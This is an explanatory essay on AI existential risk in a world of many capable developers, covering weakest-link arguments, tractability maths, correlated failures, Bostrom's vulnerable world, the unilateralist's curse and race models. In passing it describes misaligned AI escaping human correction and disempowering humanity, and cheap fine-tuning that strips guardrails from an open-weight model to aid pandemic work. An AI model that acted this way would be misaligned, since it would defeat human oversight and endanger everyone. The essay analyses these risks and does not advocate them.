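# Can the risk of AI catastrophe be reduced worldwide when many actors know how to build AI?

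## What is the worry, and what would make it tractable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work, including research, about as well as skilled people or better. Some researchers fear that AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Much of the discussion concerns the frontier, which is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers that build them. If nobody else could ever build AGI, the task would be to get those developers to be careful.

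Others may well be able to build it, though. Researchers publish many of their methods, and developers repeat one another's results. The main physical input is compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and it is getting cheaper. Some actors don't need to build anything. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run and alter the model, and some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. So the number of companies, governments, groups and individuals with a dangerous system could grow large, and making most of them careful might not be enough.

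### The argument and its weak points

In its barest form the argument has four premises.

1. Know-how spreads. What one developer works out, others learn from publications, from leaks or by their own attempts.
2. Compute gets cheaper and algorithms need less of it, so actors with small budgets can later do what only the richest could do at first.
3. Unsafe AGI may be easier to build than safe AGI.
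4. One failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe for everyone.

If all four premises hold, the outcome depends on the least careful participant, which makes this a weakest-link problem. The first two describe measurable trends. Most of the disagreement is about the last two, which are conjectures about systems that nobody had built when the argument was developed.

Asya Bergal gave an early and unusually explicit statement of the worry for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, considered scenarios in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build the safe kind. She thought them particularly likely if:

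- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI;
- software, rather than compute, limits AI progress;
- the compute within reach of individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI follows from existing techniques more directly than safe AGI does;
- organisations cannot keep software secret for long, because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it.

The condition about software matters because a lead that depends on an idea disappears when the idea gets out, while a lead that depends on an enormous stock of chips survives even if the owner publishes everything. Bergal based her intuition on the machine learning of her day, in which large organisations made most of the progress and smaller teams followed closely with far fewer resources. She also described a variant in which safe AGI comes first but cannot protect the world against unsafe AGI built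 soon afterwards. She was unsure whether she had found a distinct class of scenarios, and asked readers whether it deserved attention.

One reader of Bergal objected that a few actors will be able to build AGI before many can, and that one of the few will probably do it. This reader expected things to get much better or much worse very quickly after that, so later builders would hardly matter. The objector allowed two exceptions. A large stock of cheap hardware might already exist when someone finds the missing idea, or a ban might hold for years while the cost of breaking it falls. Another reader doubted that the first AGI would have so much influence. He imagined one system that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly worse ones at $100 million each, and a million even worse ones at $10,000 each. Each tier costs the same in total, and the best system never outweighs the rest. He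 noted that this picture fails if copies are cheap to run, because the best system would then be everywhere.

How fast compute requirements fall may depend on how mature the method is. One reply to Bergal pointed out that people haven't yet worked out how to run a pioneering algorithm efficiently, so a result that takes massive compute today may take far less within a year. A well-known algorithm that barely works on the world's largest cluster has less room for such gains, and a similar drop could take a couple of years.

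Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, claimed in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that within two years of the leading actor gaining the power to destroy the world with AI, five other actors will have it too, followed by weaker and weaker ones. If all the powerful actors refrain from building such AI, on his account they postpone the deadline for preventing catastrophe but can't remove it unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. He argues that building only weak, harmless systems doesn't help either, because someone else will build a strong one.

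Yudkowsky offers no data for the two-year figure, and elsewhere in the same essay he puts the interval before the next dangerous project at six months, one year or three years. The figure is better read as a guess at the catch-up lag, the time between the first system reaching a capability and another class of actors having it. His conclusion depends on this lag being short compared with the time it takes to make the world safe, not on its exact length.

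*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), a talk by the physicist Michael Nielsen, gives the clearest recent defence of the claim that unsafe AGI is easier to build than safe AGI. Nielsen argues that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple engineering goal, because a system's success can be checked against reality. Guardrails are a harder goal because they are complicated, people disagree about where they belong, and the agreed boundary keeps moving. They can also be removed. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of additional training made an open-weight model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents.

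This makes a good case that some builders will leave the guardrails out. It is weaker as a case that safety in general costs a lot. A system that ignores its operator's wishes is a bad product, so developers have commercial reasons to solve at least part of the problem. The usual name for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a system safely is the safety tax, and its size is an open question. When eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through Yudkowsky's list for *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, they named the overhead of aligned over unaligned AGI as one of the cruxes behind their disagreements. ("Aligned" here means that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend.)

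The remaining premise is that one failure may be enough. Yudkowsky argues that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody can learn from one that kills everyone, so alignment has to work on what he calls the first critical try. He thinks ordinary science would solve the problem if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that there is a first critical try, but argues that researchers can learn what to expect by first studying failures in weaker systems. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, expressed a similar view in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025. Shah sees some risk at the point where systems first become able to take over, but expects people to see problems coming and to work on them by trial and error beforehand.

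This reply has a gap in a world of many actors. Only those who run the trials, and those who listen to them, learn from trial and error. A latecomer who ignores the lessons still faces a first critical try of its own. Whether failing it would be fatal depends on what the rest of the world has built by then.

### Loss of control and misuse

"Failure" covers two dangers. In loss of control, an AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and people can no longer stop or correct it. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds mistakes and structural risks. It treats mistakes as less threatening because they involve no adversary and ordinary testing does much to address them. Structural risks, which include many harms that arise between several parties,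 often each need their own response. The company's technical strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. For misuse, it checks whether a model is capable of causing severe harm and, if so, adds security and limits deployment. For misalignment, it starts with good oversight of the system.

The two dangers also involve different sets of actors. For loss of control, the dangerous actors are at first those who can build or substantially modify a powerful system, and almost none of them want to lose control of it. Most of them would welcome a cheap, reliable method of alignment, so publishing one would remove much of the risk. For misuse, the dangerous actors include anyone who can get hold of a copy. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, and made several attacks that killed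 dozens. Giving the cult a better method of making AI obey would not have reduced the danger it posed.

Making AI more obedient might even increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They find that some approaches to alignment would in principle leave the risk of misuse unchanged, but they think that in practice many current techniques, and foreseeable improvements on them, plausibly increase it.

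Christiano and Nielsen disagree about which danger is larger. Christiano thinks AI systems are much more likely to deliberately disempower humanity than people are to destroy themselves with some physical technology. Nielsen worries more about the power that superhuman AI would give to whoever holds it, and about the chance that it would uncover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists, but engineered viruses are one candidate. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that societies will control the equipment, screen orders for genetic material and use the police, as they have with earlier threats. He expects these measures to work for a while but doubts that they will keep up.

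### What "tractable" means

People who find this argument convincing often conclude that the problem is hopeless, or at least so hard that effort belongs elsewhere. That conclusion is about tractability, a term with a precise definition in the literature on choosing between problems. The framework behind it multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry, Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013, for a project that later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt developed the quantitative version in late 2014:

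- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" between the first and the second, and "% increase in resources" between the second and the third. The result is the good done per extra dollar.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 1,000 units of good, that the world spends $100 million a year on it, and that a 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of it. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it does 100 units of good, or one unit for every $10,000. If the world were already spending $1 billion, the same $1 million would be a 0.1% increase and do a tenth as much good, even though the problem would be just as tractable.

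So a problem can be very hard without being intractable. Even if nobody expects to solve it completely, each increase in effort can still solve a fair share of it.

Tractability arguably varies surprisingly little from one problem to another. Suppose a baseline problem has a 10% chance of being solved when resources double. For a problem ten times less tractable, a doubling gives only a 1% chance. If each further doubling adds about the same, an expected 10% takes ten doublings, which multiply resources by 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000. Very few problems that people can solve at all are that hard. With 1,000 times the present resources, humanity would surely have a better than 10% chance of settling a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. One doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and such opportunities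 are rare. Most problems therefore lie within a factor of ten on either side of the baseline, so their tractability varies by a factor of about 100.

This weakens a common argument for dismissing large risks. Suppose someone accepts that AI catastrophe is 300 times more important than some other problem, but thinks it is probably 100 times less tractable. If the two are equally neglected, AI catastrophe keeps only a threefold advantage. But a hundredfold difference spans the entire plausible range of tractability, so it implies that the other problem is exceptionally easy, that AI risk is exceptionally hard to reduce, or that the usual pattern of returns does not apply.

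### Where logarithmic returns come from

Each doubling of resources usually produces the same amount of progress, so progress grows with the logarithm of resources. Let *u(R)* be the total benefit from resources *R*, and let *U* be the benefit of solving the whole problem. For a small increase in resources, tractability is *R·u′(R)/U*. If *u(R) = a·ln R + b*, then *u′(R) = a/R*, the *R* cancels, and tractability is *a/U*. Tractability therefore doesn't depend on past spending, which affects only neglectedness.

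For a single problem, not knowing how hard it is can be enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the solution might cost anything from $1 million to $1 trillion, and each doubling of spending in that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. There are about twenty doublings, so each has about a 5% chance.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4*, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many disparate problems, based on how the difficulties of those problems are spread. In a companion essay, he assumes that difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems do not bring systematically larger benefits, and that no single discovery dwarfs the others. Each order of magnitude of difficulty then contains a similar number of problems with a similar total benefit, but solving them takes ten times the resources needed for the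 order below. If people solve the easier problems first, each equal amount of progress therefore takes ten times the resources of the one before.

The law's prediction fits some data. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States grew roughly linearly while spending on drug research grew exponentially. He considers the law only a good first approximation, like Moore's law, and expects it to break down at the beginning and end of a field. Returns may be higher than the logarithm predicts early on and lower near the end.

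### Why the assumption may fail here

Preventing AI catastrophe in a world of many actors departs from this model in at least two ways.

A given kind of work may have a hard upper limit on how much it can reduce risk. Technical alignment research, for example, helps only through developers who use it. If 70% of the risk comes from developers who would adopt a good method and 30% from developers who would not, no amount of funding for that research could remove more than 70% of the risk. The rule that tractability stays within a factor of 100 applies to problems and may not hold for a particular approach to them.

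Defining a problem too broadly can make work on it look more valuable than it is. Suppose we redefine a plan to vaccinate 100 people so that it also covers 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, neglectedness barely changes, and under the rule of thumb, tractability falls by at most a hundredfold. The plan therefore looks ten times better, although the next dollar still vaccinates the same people. Redefining "improve safety at five companies" as "prevent AI catastrophe everywhere" can inflate its apparent value in the same way. The remedy is to measure importance only over the part of the risk that the work could reach.

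The other departure is that partial coverage may solve little. Cotton-Barratt's derivation adds up separate benefits, each worth having alone, but in a weakest-link problem the value of closing one gap depends on whether the others are closed. Returns can then stay near zero for a long stretch and rise steeply near the end. Vaccine funding in early 2020 was similar, in that going from $1 million to $2 million could not have supplied billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference.

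How badly this applies to AI depends on how likely each remaining actor is to fail. If any unrestrained actor would certainly cause a catastrophe, restraining nine out of ten only delays it, but if each has a small chance of causing one, restraining any of them reduces the risk. One reader of Bergal's essay guessed that an actor able to build unaligned AGI would do so with a probability of about 1%, held back by law or by common knowledge of the danger. Another thought this far too optimistic, having met two people who wanted to build AGI and been alarmed by both. Neither view is strong evidence, but whether restraining only some actors is nearly worthless or quite valuable depends on which is closer to the truth.

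A problem can also be intractable because nobody has a plan of attack, as with teleportation. AI risk seems different, because there is work that people know how to start. The DeepMind researchers listed control of compute, publication norms and demonstrations of misalignment as possible work towards cooperation, though any of these may fail.

### Removing the risk, lowering it, and adding effort

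Much of the disagreement over tractability comes from confusing three questions: whether anyone can eliminate the risk, whether anyone can reduce it, and whether extra effort would reduce it further.

Yudkowsky is mostly answering the first question. He holds that whoever first has AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He offers this as a rough measure of the power required, not as a proposal. By that standard, an action that only delays everyone else by two years fails.

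Christiano rejects this standard, arguing that the risk can fall a great deal without any single pivotal act. Aligned systems could speed up alignment research, show people convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and take up resources that an unaligned system would otherwise have used to grow. The DeepMind team disagreed with the idea of a pivotal act more than with almost anything else on Yudkowsky's list, mainly because it assumes one sudden move by a small group. They were divided on whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI. One member thought an agreement among Western laboratories alone might be feasible, and might provide more time or even end the period of greatest danger.

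A fall in the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15% would be an enormous gain, but the answer to the first question would still be "no". The third question would also remain open, because tractability in the formal sense concerns only the effect of the next increase in resources. The risk might have fallen because chips stayed expensive, without anyone campaigning for it, or the most useful work might already have all the people it can absorb.

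Extra resources can also do harm. Nielsen argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities while leaving the world just as vulnerable to dangerous technologies. If he is right, an extra million dollars for such work could lower the risk of losing control of AI but raise the total risk. The work's tractability would then be negative when measured against the whole problem.

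## How does the danger grow with the number of actors?

Suppose that *N* actors can each build a dangerous AI system, and that each has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If their failures are independent, one actor gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

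The values in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured *p* for AI, and the table does not estimate how many actors there are.

| Number of actors | *p* = 0.1% a year | *p* = 1% a year | *p* = 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 41% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

While the total risk is small, it is close to *N* × *p*, the number of actors times the risk from each, so doubling the number of actors roughly doubles the total. The total levels off as it approaches 100%, and extra caution then achieves very little. With 100 actors at 0.1% each, halving everyone's risk cuts the total from 9.5% to 4.9%. With 100 actors at 10% each, halving everyone's risk still leaves the total above 99%. Two people who agree on the number of actors can therefore disagree about whether it is worth making developers more careful, because one of them assumes a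 much higher *p*.

### Reaching most actors but not the worst

Real actors differ in how careful they are. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that 95 of 100 actors each carry a 0.5% risk per year and the other five each carry 10%. The probability that all of them get through the year safely is 0.995⁹⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.37, so the total risk is 63%. A programme that removed all risk from the 95 would reduce the total by only about a third, to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

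Removing all risk from the five instead would leave 38%. The reckless 5% of actors account for slightly more than half of the danger, as measured by −ln(1 − *p*), which adds up across independent actors. The 95 contribute 0.48 and the five contribute 0.53.

The two programmes together reduce the risk by more than the sum of what each would achieve alone. Making the five reckless developers safe lowers the total risk by 25 percentage points while the 95 careful ones are still dangerous, but by 41 points once the 95 are safe. So work on careful developers makes later work on reckless ones more valuable, even if its own effect looks disappointing. The number of developers who have signed up to a safety standard is a poor measure of progress, particularly if those who sign would have been careful anyway.

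### Failures with a common cause

AI developers are doubtful candidates for independent failure, because they read the same papers and train their systems in similar ways. If a standard training method stops working once systems pass a certain level of ability, it may stop working for everyone. If 100 actors each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 63% when their failures are independent. In principle, it could be as low as 1%, if they would all fail together, or as high as 100%, if exactly one would fail in every possible case.

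Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method everyone uses has a hidden flaw. If it does, each actor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, nobody causes one. Each actor's overall risk is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is now about 10%.

| Situation | Independent failures | One possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 actors at 1% | 63% | 10% |
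| 90 of the 100 made completely safe | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Everyone replaces the shared method with a sound one | 63% | 0% |

Dealing with the actors one at a time is very effective when their failures are independent, but much less effective when the danger comes from a flaw they share. One published correction could remove the shared flaw if the actors adopted it.

The risk of losing control of AI probably has a large shared component, because every developer faces the same underlying difficulty of aligning powerful AI. The risk of misuse depends more on individual people's motives, which vary, though it isn't fully independent across actors because one successful attack can give others the idea. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that different catastrophic AGI risks may also be anti-correlated, since learning that misaligned systems could not realistically take over might make catastrophic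 misuse more likely.

### Weakest links, best shots and total effort

Economists have terms for these differences. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, classified public goods by how individual contributions combine. In one of his examples, each landowner on a low-lying island builds a stretch of the sea wall. The lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, so flood protection is a weakest-link good. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. An aggregate-effort good depends on the sum of everyone's contributions.

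Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the same distinctions to problems between countries. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could return from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, and limiting climate change depends on total emissions. Barrett has a separate category for mutual restraint, in which countries provide a good by not doing something. An agreement to hold back AI development would belong in that category.

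AI risk includes problems of each kind. Finding a reliable alignment method is mostly a best-shot problem, because one team can find and publish it. Keeping a dangerous discovery or a set of weights secret is a weakest-link problem, because one leak is enough. Slow-moving harms look more like aggregate-effort problems. An overview of AI governance by AI Safety Fundamentals, an educational programme, mentions a possible scenario in which many businesses, though only a small share of the total, deploy somewhat capable misaligned systems and humanity permanently loses power as a result.

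AI risk as a whole is a true weakest-link problem only if *p* is close to 100%. When *p* is small and failures are independent, reducing any one actor's risk by a percentage point reduces the total risk by about the same amount. Calling AI risk a weakest-link problem correctly describes how a catastrophe might start, but it can make partial measures seem less useful than they are.

### When a few people want destruction

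Malice is one reason *p* might be large. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A bomb actually needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom regards this as luck, because nobody knew bombs would be hard to make before doing the physics.

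His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives this condition three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes;
- no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are involved;
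- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the people in this last group the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

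Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. The last column of this table adds a plausible AI counterpart for each.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easily made nuclear bombs | AI that helps amateurs to engineer a pandemic |
| 2a | Powerful actors have incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | States or companies that race despite the danger |
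| 2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | A much worse form of global warming | Widespread use of unreliable but profitable systems |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Careful developers who misjudge a system |

Bostrom considers four remedies. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and ruinous, although societies can slow particular dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives could help where a few states hold the power to destroy, but it would do little to reduce Type 1 risk. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut that risk by only 5% or 10%.

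The reasoning resembles the argument for logarithmic returns. Nobody knows how many people would have to be willing to use a new technology destructively before civilisation was devastated, and this threshold could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of such people helps only if the threshold falls between the old number and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it covers between 5% and 10% of a range of three to six orders.

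That leaves preventive policing and global governance, which Bostrom thinks a general solution would require. To show what policing might involve, he describes a device that everyone would have to wear, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of global output. Policing alone would not be enough for Types 2a and 2b, where states themselves have the wrong incentives or can't agree on the rules.

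Bostrom says almost nothing about the disadvantages of such powers, an omission he acknowledges. They matter here because AI Safety Fundamentals lists AI-enabled authoritarianism as a danger of overly centralised AI development, and a surveillance state that nobody could remove might itself be an existential catastrophe. The case for Bostrom's general solution therefore depends on how likely a Type 1 technology is and whether more limited measures could deal with it. He accepts that they sometimes could. For example, if a dangerous technology at first needs special equipment and expertise, screening the people in a few laboratories would reduce the risk for several years.

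### When everyone means well

People who mean well can still cause a catastrophe. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want only the common good. Each can take some action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, without the others' consent. Each person's estimate of the action's value equals the true value plus an independent random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead.

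The most optimistic member of the group then decides for everybody. Let *V* be the true value of the action and *F* the cumulative distribution of the errors. If *V* is negative, each person wrongly approves of the action with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one person in a group of *N* does so with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. This is the same formula as for independent catastrophes, but here *p* comes from honest mistakes. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of twenty.

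*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives an AI example in which one research team wants to release a system with biological research abilities because it could save lives, while other teams think someone would use it to make weapons. The least risk-averse team decides for all of them, and if it is wrong, nobody can undo the release.

The curse also works in the other direction. When an action needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic participant can block it, just as one country can block a treaty that every country must ratify. Requiring unanimity before anyone releases a system would replace a bias toward release with a bias against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest remedies that depend on how well the people can communicate. They can pool their evidence, hold a majority vote, or defer to an existing institution. Someone who can't consult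 the others can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In an example where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold rises from 0.54 for two people to 1 for four.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that many historical advances came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so biased towards conformity that the unilateralist's curse partly corrected the bias. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites their concession about dissidents in defence of unilateral action.

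The objection has some force for AI when mistakes can do only limited harm, because society can then benefit from many experiments and absorb the failures. It is much weaker when a single mistake would be irreversible and affect everyone.

### Mistakes by well-resourced actors

The record with other dangerous technologies suggests that even the best-funded organisations may not have a *p* close to zero. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. According to Bostrom, fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

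*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives further cases from the Cold War. Pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and both superpowers' early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks. The organisations running these laboratories and systems were among the richest and most security-conscious of their day.

Such cases show that money and expertise do not eliminate the chance of a serious error. Castle Bravo also shows the kind of error that matters most when failures have a common cause. Its scientists made a mistake about physics that other teams relying on the same assumption would have made too. These cases can't provide an estimate of *p* for AI, since writers choose them because they are alarming and nobody has counted the comparable operations in which nothing went wrong.

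### When competition makes everyone less careful

So far we have assumed that each actor's risk, *p*, stays the same when others join. In a race it may rise, because a developer that expects to lose has a reason to cut corners. A larger *N* would then both create more chances for something to go wrong and raise *p*.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so at *e* =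 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also costs the team *ε/n*, because it wins one time in *n* and is then that much more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the cost balance when:

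*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*. When *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the probability is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so its caution is less likely to make a difference, while the advantage from cutting corners stays the same. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the risk with five teams from 80% to 60%.

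In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have an extra reason to take chances.

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. For *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still think merging teams is the more useful policy in most situations.

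These results assume a very simple race in which each team chooses its safety level once and nobody else builds AI after one team wins, so only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers went on to build their own systems, extra teams would add more chances of failure, even in cases where they make the winner safer.

### What later race models change

Stafford and colleagues model a race over time, in which two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, they decide whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. They can also choose a more capable but more dangerous version. Greater hostility between the states never reduces the risk, but a closer race can raise or lower it. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard waits and the risk is lower than in a close race. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly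 capable, it gambles, and the risk falls if it catches up.

They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states respond by deploying versions they would previously have considered too dangerous. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the total risk. This complicates the use of a fixed *p*, because a method that halves the chance of an accident in a given system may not halve *p* if the developer uses the gain to move faster.

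Fear of disaster can also slow a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm's system is ahead of what safety research can handle, and it would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

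Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in this model, whereas information is dangerous in the earlier one, because the players can respond to it differently. The teams in the earlier model choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speeding up and respond, so a firm loses less by holding back first. AI developers decide repeatedly, so the later model seems closer to their situation, but only if they can observe one another's progress.

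Most of these later models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states might take part. Two-player models provide little evidence about whether ten competitors would be more dangerous than two.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, varies the number of actors. He models laboratories that decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable, after AI can automate machine-learning engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. Each laboratory considers only its own share of the extra danger it creates, but gets the full benefit of improving its chance at the commercial prize.

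In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. If three laboratories had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint value, the probability would be 6%. These figures are not forecasts, because the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three laboratories would race at an assumed speed.

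Gan divides the danger by the number of laboratories, so adding a laboratory creates no extra risk unless it changes how laboratories behave. Competition therefore causes the whole rise from 53% to 81%. When he instead gives each laboratory a fixed amount of danger, extra laboratories sometimes slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one laboratory to five.

Gan's model also implies that laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. But real publication is late and incomplete, and the model leaves out malicious users and foreign rivals who would read the results. Full openness might lower *p* for the leading developers by making them more careful, but raise *N* by giving many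 other people the means to cause a catastrophe.

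## What has spread, and how fast do others catch up?

The number of actors will depend on what a newcomer still has to obtain. Building a powerful AI system takes ideas, practical know-how, skilled people, data and compute, but a newcomer who gets a trained model's weights can skip most of these.

### Who has each ingredient

Researchers have described the basic design of language models and the main ways of training them in papers that are free online. Nobody has published a recipe for AGI, but the range of plausible designs has narrowed. For example, one unsolved problem is how to keep a system on course through weeks of work. Engineers might solve it by training the system on longer tasks, by having it summarise its past work or keep notes that it can look up, or by letting it hand parts of a plan to copies of itself. Versions of all these techniques are public, so engineers who haven't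 solved the problem still know roughly which approaches to try.

Some people who followed the field say they could see a plausible route to AGI by 2020 or 2021 and that later advances were broadly predictable, but this is weak evidence because people tend to forget the other routes that once looked just as plausible. A better argument is that enough compute could replace most of the ideas a newcomer lacks. In principle, a developer could imitate evolution by letting simple programs compete in a large simulated world until intelligence appeared. The code would be short, but nobody has anywhere near enough compute to run it, and few researchers expect AGI to arrive this way. Still, if compute keeps getting cheaper, a lack of ideas can only delay a newcomer.

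The leading laboratories hold most of the unpublished know-how, such as which training methods work at scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much one of them values it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that full disclosure would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. Anthropic also has commercial reasons for secrecy, but it would gain little by hiding what its rivals already knew.

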